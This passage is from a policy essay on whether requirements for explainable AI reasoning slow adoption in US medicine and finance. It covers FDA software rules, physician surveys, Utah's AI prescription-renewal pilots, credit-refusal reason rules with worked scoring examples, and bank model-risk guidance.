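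Credit scoring had to be legible, but lenders could easily meet that requirement. It would have delayed adoption only if lenders had been unable to get reasons from the best scoring method available. A lender today who wants a large neural network to refuse loans by itself is closer to that position. Credit scoring was also the only one of these technologies to which institutions could readily delegate decisions about individuals. MYCIN and CAD advised doctors, who could give their own reasons.

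Five cases are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a random sample. Historians of AI remember MYCIN largely because it explained itself and still wasn't used. There may be forgotten programs that hospitals rejected for not explaining their conclusions. A federal payment is also easier to find in the records than a committee's unpublicized rejection of an opaque tool.

### Generative AI so far

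Americans have taken up generative AI much faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. In surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They estimate that adoption of the personal computer was about 20% three years after IBM released its first model, and that adoption of the internet was about 30% three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic.

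Comparing the 54.6% with the 59.4% of hospitals that had electronic records in 2013 would be misleading, because a person can try a chatbot in a minute, while a hospital had to rebuild much of its daily work around its records. A fairer comparison uses the economists' estimate that American workers used generative AI for about 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025. Electric motors reached a similar share of factory power in 1899, 16 years after manufacturers first used them. Hours and horsepower measure different things, but both are better measures of how far work depends on a technology than the number of people who have tried it.

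Companies have adopted AI more slowly than individuals, though adoption among S&P 500 firms has still grown quickly since 2022 by historical standards. The early dip in profits at firms that integrate AI deeply recalls the factories of the 1890s. A bank that gives its staff a chatbot without changing any of its procedures is like a mill that used an electric motor to turn its old shaft.

Reorganising work around AI could go faster than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because AI usually arrives through software that institutions already run. With earlier technologies, manufacturers had to rearrange their plants and find a supply of power, and hospitals had to buy computers and train everyone to use them. ONC's *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024* describes electronic records in American hospitals as ubiquitous, so a vendor can add an AI feature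 in an update. Such a tool can read the laboratory results that MYCIN's users had to type in, and a doctor can ask it questions in ordinary English.

This weakens the historical case for doubting premise 4. Doctors lacked the right computers for MYCIN and would have had to type for half an hour to use it, so the demand for explanations could not delay it further. Many of those obstacles are now gone, so the same demand could be what limits deployment, even if it is no stronger than before.

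## Medicine: what must be explained, and what is being used

American medicine is a good place to look for delay, because federal law lets some software reach doctors sooner if they can check the basis of its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise a medical device before anyone sells it, and software that helps diagnose or treat disease can count as a device. In 2016, Congress exempted certain software that advises health professionals, so developers can release it without FDA review.

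### The exemption for advice that doctors can check

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four criteria in the law. Software must meet all of them:

1. It does not take in or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records, clinical studies or guidelines.
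3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its developer intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern. Software can use a radiologist's written report on a mammogram but not the mammogram itself. The third criterion excludes software that advises patients directly or is meant to replace the professional's judgement.

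The fourth criterion contains the demand for legible reasoning. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- the product's purpose, and which professionals and patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be;
- in plain language, the general method (which can be machine learning), the data behind it and the results of the studies that validated it;
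- for each patient, the relevant facts and any data that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in what they disclose. Both programs use the patient's diagnosis and details such as age to search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments. The first, which ranks chemotherapy drugs, is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and explains the ranking. The second, which ranks treatments for depression, shows the doctor which inputs it uses but doesn't supply the full reports or identify the best matches, so it is a device. Its developer could probably make it exempt by adding documents and links, without changing how it ranks treatments.

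Another example program is harder to fix. It reads the written report on a woman's mammogram, along with her other records, and suggests follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but it still fails the fourth criterion because the doctor can't tell what information it took from the records, whether the developer tested it on independent and varied data, or which variables most influenced its suggestions.

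Only the last of these complaints is about how the program reached a particular result. The FDA mostly asks for evidence of validation, or sources that a doctor can open. The guidance sets no test of whether the variables a developer lists actually determined the recommendation, so a post-hoc method such as SHAP might be enough. The law therefore seems to require a readable account more than a faithful one, and developers can supply a readable account fairly easily. Developers of general-purpose language models may find the data requirement harder to meet, because they train the models on so much text that they could hardly describe it in a way that lets a doctor judge whether it represents her patients.

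The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways. The FDA's commissioner at the time presented the January 2026 revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but the law firm Covington concluded that it kept much of the existing policy (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

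### When an explanation can't speed up release

Software that analyses images fails the first criterion, so a program that measures a tumour on a scan is still a device even if it explains every step accurately and simply.

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. A program that warns of sepsis is therefore a device even if it lists all the reasons for its warning.

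The FDA illustrates the difference with two programs for lung transplants. One uses a patient's clinical characteristics and published evidence to estimate the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after the operation. A professional reviews the estimate while planning the transplant and discussing it with the patient. The other predicts death during the operation or the hospital stay from near-real-time measurements of the patient's body, and staff use the prediction to escalate care immediately. The FDA intends to enforce device requirements only for the second program.

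A surgeon using the first program has days to compare its sources with what she knows about the patient, while a nurse using the second may have minutes. The second program also seems to fail the first criterion, because repeated measurements form a pattern. Making the second program more legible would not solve either problem.

The first program isn't exempt under the law either. The FDA reads the third criterion as covering software that offers options, but this program gives a specific estimate. If only one output is clinically appropriate, the agency has chosen not to enforce the requirements against software that meets the other criteria. A developer who relies on this policy has less protection than one whose product clearly meets all four criteria, because the agency could change it without a new law.

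Legibility therefore speeds up release for a fairly narrow class of software that gives professionals non-urgent advice based on written records. The time saved is probably modest. The FDA aims to complete the most common kind of device review within 90 days, not counting time waiting for the developer to answer questions. Preparing the application takes longer, especially if the developer needs new tests. An opaque tool might arrive several months later than a legible one, or perhaps a year or two later in a bad case.

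### Opaque tools under device review

The FDA can clear AI devices even when nobody can follow how their software reaches its results. Most go through 510(k) clearance, in which the developer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Of the 1,247 AI devices on an earlier version of the FDA's list, 1,195 (96%) had come through this process, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

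The list had grown to 1,614 by September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, which also reports that 76% of the 1,451 devices authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study that found few devices for many specialties that account for much of American medical care. Neural networks that read images are among the hardest models to explain, so if opacity were the main obstacle to authorisation, radiology would probably have fewer authorised devices than other specialties.

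The FDA can authorise an AI device that no one has shown to help patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. A device without such a trial can still have good evidence of accuracy, but hospitals often have to buy without knowing whether a tool will improve care.

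It is much harder to find out how often doctors use these devices. In *NEJM AI*, Kevin Wu and colleagues reported a search of 11 billion American billing claims, from January 2018 to June 2023, for codes created for medical AI. Only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and detecting diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims, although the FDA had by then authorised over 500 devices. These numbers are old, and they miss every tool that a hospital pays for from its own budget, which probably includes most radiology software, so they are better evidence that insurers rarely paid separately for AI than that doctors rarely used it.

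The use of AI in imaging is therefore probably limited mainly by money, together with weak evidence of benefit. An AI image reader that explained its output perfectly would still need device review, and a hospital would still have to pay for it. Mammography software spread quickly once Medicare paid extra for it, even though it explained very little. Radiologists might use some tools more, or more sensibly, if they could see what the software had responded to, but there is no evidence in the authorisation or billing figures that hospitals would buy them much sooner.

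### What doctors already use

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians between January 15 and February 2, 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% of those who answered the question about use had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

A higher figure, 81%, is better known. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports it as the share of physicians who use AI and as more than double the 2023 rate. But the 81% includes 9% who weren't sure which AI applications their practice offered. The 2023 survey had no such answer, so its 38% should be compared with the 72%. Use has therefore nearly doubled in three years. This comparison is still imperfect, because the AMA added two applications to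 its list in 2026 and began counting some incomplete questionnaires.

Physicians mostly use AI to find and write text:

| Use of AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
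| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Diagnosis comes last in this table, but its slow growth is weak evidence that doctors are holding back from AI whose reasoning they can't follow. Translation grew even less, and doctors seldom care how a translation program chose its words, as long as they are right. Many physicians also have little need for help with diagnosis. Among those who considered AI help with diagnosis relevant to their work, 45% were already using it or expected to start within the year, compared with 70% for research summaries.

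Literature search has spread fastest, and it is where the demand for reasons is easiest to meet. A doctor who asks which drug a guideline recommends can open the guideline. She can also try a search tool without waiting for her hospital to buy anything. The FDA's examples of exempt software include programs that match a patient's details to published studies. Doctors need legible sources, but the tools already provide them, so the demand hardly slows adoption. Quality may be the bigger problem, since many of the sources cited in the CORA trial didn't support the answers.

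A doctor who has just seen a patient can check an AI-drafted note against her memory without knowing how the AI chose its words, although she could miss something it left out. The AMA found that 57% to 58% of physicians were enthusiastic about documentation tools, but only 28% were using them. Many of the enthusiastic physicians are probably waiting for their employers to buy a tool and connect it to the hospital's records, or to approve its handling of patient data. Privacy concerns fit this explanation, since 71% of physicians were concerned about patient privacy when using AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% when the institution provided them. The main limit on the use of documentation tools is therefore probably institutional purchasing, including the privacy checks and technical work it requires.

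### What doctors say would persuade them

The AMA also asked physicians how important 21 features would be in getting them to adopt AI. Of the physicians, 88% considered validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted body, with monitoring over time, important, and 86% said the same of data privacy assurances from their own practice or hospital and its records vendor. The other leading features were a way to report problems, coverage by standard malpractice insurance and smooth integration with electronic records.

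None of these leading requirements is an explanation of how the AI reached its output. That doesn't prove physicians are indifferent to explanations, since the published results name only a few of the 21 features. Majorities also rated all but two of the features important, and doctors didn't have to give anything up to rate one more feature important.

Ranking is a better test because it forces physicians to choose. Physicians ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability rules came top, with an average rank of 3.0, and 31% of physicians put them first. Monitoring of products after release came next, at 3.4. Requirements to tell patients that AI is being used came last, at 4.8. A duty to explain the AI's reasoning was not among the options, so the ranking doesn't show how much physicians would value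 one.

Physicians could still want explanations as a way to get something else on these lists, such as protection from liability. A doctor who expects to be held liable for the AI's mistakes has good reason to examine its reasoning. If the law made the manufacturer liable, or her insurance covered the tool, she might care much less. Clearer liability rules could therefore reduce the demand for legible reasoning.

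Few products offer the validation that physicians say they want. In a smaller group of 422 physicians who chose the two kinds of evidence they look for, half chose peer-reviewed literature and 40% chose American clinical trials. Lunde found peer-reviewed publications for only 12 of 1,357 devices. If physicians acted on their stated standards, the lack of such evidence would hold back far more tools than the lack of explanations, but the spread of mammography software showed that they don't always act on them.

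### AI that decides without a doctor

A few medical AI systems already make delegated decisions. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It tells a primary care clinic whether to refer the patient, and no specialist has to read the photographs first. The developer had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and colleagues reported that it detected about 87% of the patients whose disease called for referral and correctly cleared about 91% of the others. The FDA accepted this evidence for a neural-network system. The task was narrow, however, and a specialist can examine anyone the system refers.

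Utah is trying a broader use of AI. In January 2026, a company called Doctronic began a pilot there in which a chatbot handles prescription renewals. It confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the chatbot is allowed to renew 191 drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control.

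The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews every renewal. In the second, Doctronic will check 10% of cases, and in the third it will check a random sample. As of about August 2026, the pilot was still in the first phase, so a doctor was still approving each of the AI's decisions.

Results from the first five months imply roughly the following for every 100 requests:

| | AI recommended renewal | AI did not recommend renewal |
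|---|---|---|
| Reviewing doctor agreed | 66 | 19 |
| Reviewing doctor disagreed | 6 (asked for more information) | 9 (thought the AI too cautious) |

When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI had recommended it. For about two in every 100 requests, the AI recommended a renewal that neither doctor would have approved on the information available. According to slides from the State of Utah, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and the disagreements generally involved mild risks.

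The results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. They may also have agreed with the AI too readily if they saw its recommendation before forming their own opinion. The state has started an independent review. Agreement between doctors and the AI also doesn't show whether patients did as well as they would have after an appointment.

The law was the first obstacle. State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A Utah programme lets officials waive state rules for promising AI products, and Doctronic launched under such a waiver. Federal law is less settled. Doctronic considers its service part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, while some experts think it needs FDA authorisation. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan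 to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The exemption for decision support covers only software that advises a professional, so Doctronic's AI, which renews prescriptions by itself, couldn't qualify however clearly it explained each renewal.

Doctors objected strongly to the pilot. Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to halt it, citing the danger of automatically renewing drugs that can have side effects or interact with other drugs. The board's head complained that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news. In a letter to the board, the American College of Physicians objected to any renewal without a physician's review and accountability at the time, adding that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Explaining each renewal would answer very little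 of these objections, because they are about safety, responsibility and who had a say.

Utah has relied mainly on restrictions and audits. In a second pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew some psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI cannot issue new prescriptions, change doses or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must pass the case to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania, or if the patient asks for a person. The state has not waived anyone's liability for harm. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* adds that Legion must report monthly on renewals, complaints, adverse outcomes and how often clinicians agreed with the AI.

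Despite the criticism, Utah expanded the programme in October 2026 by approving three more pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One is the first in which AI writes initial prescriptions. It is an acne service from Nolla Health, starting at $4.99 a month, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on to the state's programme. Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI too, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

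The law on who may prescribe was therefore the main barrier to autonomous prescribing, at least until Utah waived it. An AI with perfect explanations would have faced the same law, and Doctronic launched soon after getting its waiver. Since then, the main barrier has probably been validation, because a company must pass each stage of review before its AI can act alone. Liability could well be the next barrier, because no doctor signs the prescription when the AI acts alone.

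The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative AI. Under its August 2026 discussion paper, products would need more evidence the more independently they act and the more harm a wrong output could do. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers get devices authorised, gives some of the paper's examples. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks as less risky than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, even if AI does both alone.

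The paper proposes testing these products somewhat as medicine tests doctors. Developers would first run them through benchmarks covering safety, clinical skill, consistency and the ability to carry out tasks, then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, using anything from past patient records to a prospective trial. None of the ten proposed benchmark areas is the ability to explain accurately how the AI reached its answer. The closest is calibration, meaning that the AI should be unsure when it has reason to be. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The paper is only a request for comments and changes no rules, but it points towards accepting validation in place of legible reasoning, even for AI that acts alone.

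The FDA has barely begun to authorise devices that use generative AI. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts none as of September 2026, but Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared one from a company called UpDoc in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, under a clinician's supervision. If so, the language model talks to the patient while rules that a doctor can read determine the medical advice. Developers who find it hard to explain or validate a language model's clinical judgement may copy this design. That would let them release a product sooner, but patients would miss out on anything beyond conversation that the model can do better than the protocol.

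## Finance: reasons for refused credit, model supervision and current use

American law gives applicants a firm right to know why a bank refused them credit, even if the bank uses AI. A bank's supervisor can also ask how the bank knows that its models work, but this demand was always looser, and the US agencies relaxed it further in April 2026.

### Reasons for a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender that turns down a complete application normally has 30 days to send an adverse action notice, which gives the applicant the lender's specific, principal reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, so saying that her score was too low isn't enough.

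However, the regulation's official commentary requires little detail. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason, and the commentary states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The reasons must therefore be faithful but need not be very informative. The FDA's exemption for decision support is almost the reverse, since it requires a readable account but includes no test of whether that account is faithful.

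Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with four features and approves anyone with at least 170 points. One applicant gets 120:

| Feature | Her points | Maximum | Points lost from maximum | Average of applicants who just passed | Points below that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 45 | 90 | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Share of credit limit used | 25 | 60 | 35 | 50 | 25 |
| Years in current job | 20 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 5 |
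| Age of oldest account | 30 | 40 | 10 | 38 | 8 |
| Total | 120 | 250 | 130 | 173 | 53 |

If the lender names the two factors on which she fell furthest below the maximum points, it will cite her missed payments and her years in her job. But people who just pass also lose many points for their jobs, so her job hardly explains why the lender refused her and accepted them. The commentary suggests comparing her with applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. Comparing her with those who just passed gives the share of her credit limit she uses and her missed payments as the principal reasons. The commentary allows other methods if they give substantially similar results, but counting from the maximum does not do so here.

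Once the lender has chosen a comparison, it only has to subtract. The applicant can also work out what to change if the lender shows her the scorecard. Full marks for missed payments would add 45 points, and full marks for credit use would add 35. Neither alone would get her to 170, but together they would take her to 200.

### When features interact

Now suppose the lender switches to a model in which features interact. It still gives 120 points to this applicant and 173 to a typical applicant who narrowly passes. The 53-point difference has three parts: 19 for using so much of her credit limit, 20 for the combination of missed payments and a short time in her job, and 14 for the combination of missed payments and no old account.

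The lender could look for the principal reasons for refusing her in at least three sensible ways. It could start with the typical applicant and change one feature at a time to match hers, or start with her and change one feature at a time to match the typical applicant's. It could also use SHAP, which here splits the points for each combination equally between the two features involved.

| Feature | Points the typical applicant loses with her value | Points she gains with the typical value | SHAP |
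|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0 | 34 | 17 |
| Share of credit limit used | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Years in current job | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Age of oldest account | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Changing the typical applicant gives credit use as the only reason. Changing her features gives missed payments and years in her job, while SHAP gives credit use and missed payments. All three calculations describe the model correctly, but they measure different things, and the phrase "principal reasons" doesn't specify which one the lender should use. The commentary's comparisons don't specify this either, because they start from a separate score for each factor.

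The choice matters to the applicant. If the notice listed missed payments and her job, and she fixed both, she would gain 34 points, not 54, because the two reasons share 20 points. Her score would then be 154, and the lender would refuse her again.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Financial Stability Institute, which helps financial supervisors around the world, lists several weaknesses of post-hoc explanation methods. One is that there is no accepted measure of whether their explanations are correct or complete. The paper also cites research finding that these methods can't supply unique, truthful reasons when the people giving and receiving them have opposed interests. A lender and an applicant it has refused fit that description fairly well. The lender could choose whichever method gave the least awkward reasons without misstating anything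 about its model.

For ordinary customers, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest counterfactuals, such as telling someone that she would have got the mortgage if her average debt had been 15% lower. These are easier to use, but they also require a choice between possible changes. The applicant above could pass by fixing her credit use and her missed payments, or by fixing her credit use, her time in her job and the age of her oldest account. To decide which change is smaller, the lender has to compare a missed payment with a year of employment.

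Language models make it even harder to identify why credit was refused. They generate each word partly at random, so the same application can produce different answers. If a second run would have approved the applicant, it is hard to say that her credit use was the reason for the refusal.

A lender that adds human review would still need true reasons from its model when staff refuse an applicant. Approvals need no adverse action notice, so a lender could let an opaque model approve some applicants and send the rest to staff. But under the commentary, if a score neither approves nor refuses an applicant and a person then refuses her, the reasons must come from both the score and the person's assessment.

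### The present state of the credit rules

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, published two circulars, in 2022 and 2023, on how these duties apply to AI. The first said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The second said that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if the real reason was something else. It isn't clear how firmly the bureau still supports either circular, but they only interpret the law, so lenders would still have to give accurate reasons without them.

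The bureau has since changed Regulation B in three other ways, none of which concerns adverse action notices. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking policy that harmed a protected group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* notes that opponents have asked a federal court in the District of Columbia to strike down the rule.

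If the rule survives, lenders will have less legal reason to check how an opaque model affects different groups. The notices sent to refused applicants would then be one of the few places where the model's faults might show.

Amodei's remark that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" for mortgage assessments is therefore too broad. US law requires lenders to give true reasons when they refuse someone credit, but it doesn't prohibit complex models. The requirement is a serious obstacle for a language model that decides alone and a small one for a scorecard.

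### What supervisors ask of a bank's models

Bank supervisors want to know whether a model as a whole is sound, because bad models can lose a bank a great deal of money. Banks test, approve and monitor their models through procedures called model risk management. From 2011, large American banks followed SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On April 17, 2026, these agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2.

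The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a process that would be familiar to anyone who had used the old guidance. A bank keeps a list of its models and pays most attention to those that affect large portfolios or serve important purposes, such as meeting regulatory requirements. Independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed then challenge it. Their validation has three parts:

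- **Conceptual soundness:** They check whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense.
- **Outcomes analysis:** They compare its predictions with what happened. If it predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 4% did, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** They check whether it still works as customers, products and markets change.

Only conceptual soundness requires understanding how the model works. A validator can read a scorecard and ask why a long time in one job earns 60 points, but she can't do this with a neural network. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that most model guidance around the world, including SR 11-7, implied a need for explainability without mentioning it. Under SR 11-7, for example, business staff were expected to question a model's assumptions when its outputs made no sense. The paper also notes that such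 guidance gives higher risk ratings to models that are complex and hard to explain, and so, ironically, requires the most explanation for them.

SR 26-2 loosens this. It says examining a model's theory may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others. A bank could therefore validate an opaque model by comparing it with a simpler one and checking its results. The guidance also allows a bank that urgently needs a model to use it before validation is complete, under tighter controls. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

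Under the new guidance, supervisors will also not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, so they can no longer object to a model just because the bank's paperwork doesn't explain it in the way the guidance recommends. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, as it might when a bank loses heavily on a model it never understood.

At the same time, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and its handbook for examiners. The handbook had been more explicit than SR 11-7 about explainability. When a model's soundness was hard to evaluate, someone was expected to decide whether its level of explainability was appropriate to its use. American supervisors thus withdrew one of their clearest demands for legible reasoning just as banks were adopting systems that would have difficulty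 meeting it.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions) because they are new and changing quickly, so banks must rely on their own risk practices for them. This could speed up adoption, since the guidance doesn't require anyone to explain a language model. It could also slow adoption, because a cautious risk officer has no official standard to show that she has done enough.

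The agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) described this request as still to come, and by early December the agencies did not appear to have published it. The article also quoted an OCC report that listed "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI, alongside data privacy, cybersecurity and validation.

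On November 4, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for the agency's own examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, including those that make credit decisions. The OCC (2026) suggests judging a system's risk less by its technical sophistication than by the harm it could do, how much power to act the bank has given it, and how closely people watch it. A simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

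None of the sixteen components of the OCC's framework for bank use of super intelligence is titled "explainability", although examiners could raise it under model risk management or documentation. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

This light approach may not last. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which have kept AI agents outside their guidance this year.

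### Trading explanation for performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise on explainability. A bank that wanted to use a complex model would have to justify choosing it over a simpler one, for example by running both in a variety of scenarios. If the complex model was clearly and significantly better, the supervisor could allow it even though it didn't fully meet the explainability standard.

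This waiver would apply only to a model that falls slightly short of the standard, and the supervisor would consider how much harm the model could do. The bank would also need safeguards such as frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results, closer human oversight, and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt the model in extreme conditions. For the most important uses, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly if it found a serious flaw.

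Under the proposal, validation can replace part of an explanation, which counts against premise 3. The proposal would help less with large language models, whose explainability gap is not small. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves expect the lack of explanations to limit some of these models to low-risk work.

They are more cautious about the models that banks use to calculate regulatory capital, the cushion that supervisors require against losses. A bank with an approved internal model can often hold less capital than the standard method requires, so it has a motive to choose a model that makes its loans look safe. A supervisor who can't follow the model may not notice. When the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, first proposed internal models for credit risk in 2001, it warned that a "black box" that staff did not understand well would not give confidence in its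 results.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest letting banks use complex models only for certain risks, or setting a higher output floor. The floor limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own model. Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, are $100 billion under the standard method and $60 billion under its own model. The current international standard sets the floor at 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank must use $72.5 billion. If the floor for opaque models were 85%, it would have to use $85 billion, and the reduction from using its own model would shrink from $27.5 billion to $15 billion. Some banks might then prefer a readable model, even if it were slightly less accurate.

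Canada has taken a stricter line than the United States, which has no equivalent guidance for banks' use of generative AI. Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, published the final version of guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline covers models in general and treats AI and machine-learning methods as models, so Canadian banks will have to follow it for their AI when it takes effect in May 2027. Under the 2023 draft, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, validators were expected to make sure the relevant people could understand a model.

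The United Arab Emirates is stricter still about models from outside suppliers. Its central bank says such a model is not fit for purpose if the firm using it doesn't fully understand it. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every commercial language model, because suppliers disclose little about how they trained them.

### What British firms use

The most useful survey of how financial firms use AI is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint project with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the fourth in its series. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded to the survey and 86% were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warn that different firms answered each time, so the growth is only approximate.

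The 105 firms that completed the full survey also answered questions about agents. Of these, 80% had deployed some, and another 14% planned to within a year. They gave their agents quite different amounts of freedom:

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Act with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
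| Start and carry out actions with little live human involvement | 2% |

The 2% is about two firms, so it could easily have been 1% or 4%. It also understates how much firms have delegated, because nearly half had agents that carry out actions within set rules, and those agents are making delegated decisions too. Many of these decisions are probably minor, such as routing a request to the right department.

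Firms seem reluctant to delegate more serious decisions. At most 9% had, or expected to have within a year, agents that execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. This fits poorly with what most bankers in the FT Longitude survey expected by 2031, although AI could change a lot in five years.

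Opacity is only one possible reason for this reluctance. Trading firms have let conventional programs place orders for decades without having to send anyone an explanation of each trade. The risks in the same article are that trading programs might learn to manipulate prices without communicating, that many might buy or sell on similar signals at once, and that a supplier's faulty update might hit several firms together. Explaining each trade would not prevent any of these.

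### Where explainability ranks

In the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024, according to DIGIT. Only 24% of firms said they understood these suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety, as 凤凰网 reports. A rule like the Emirates' would therefore stop many British firms from using some of their most important AI.

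Firms do consider this opacity a problem. When they named constraints on using outside suppliers' AI, 40% chose information security and operational resilience, and 34% chose limited transparency. But "transparency" here covers more than the reasons for an output. A bank may also want to know what data a supplier used, where it stores customers' records or when it will change the model. If firms understood the question this way, 34% is an upper estimate of the share that see the lack of legible reasoning as a major constraint on buying AI.

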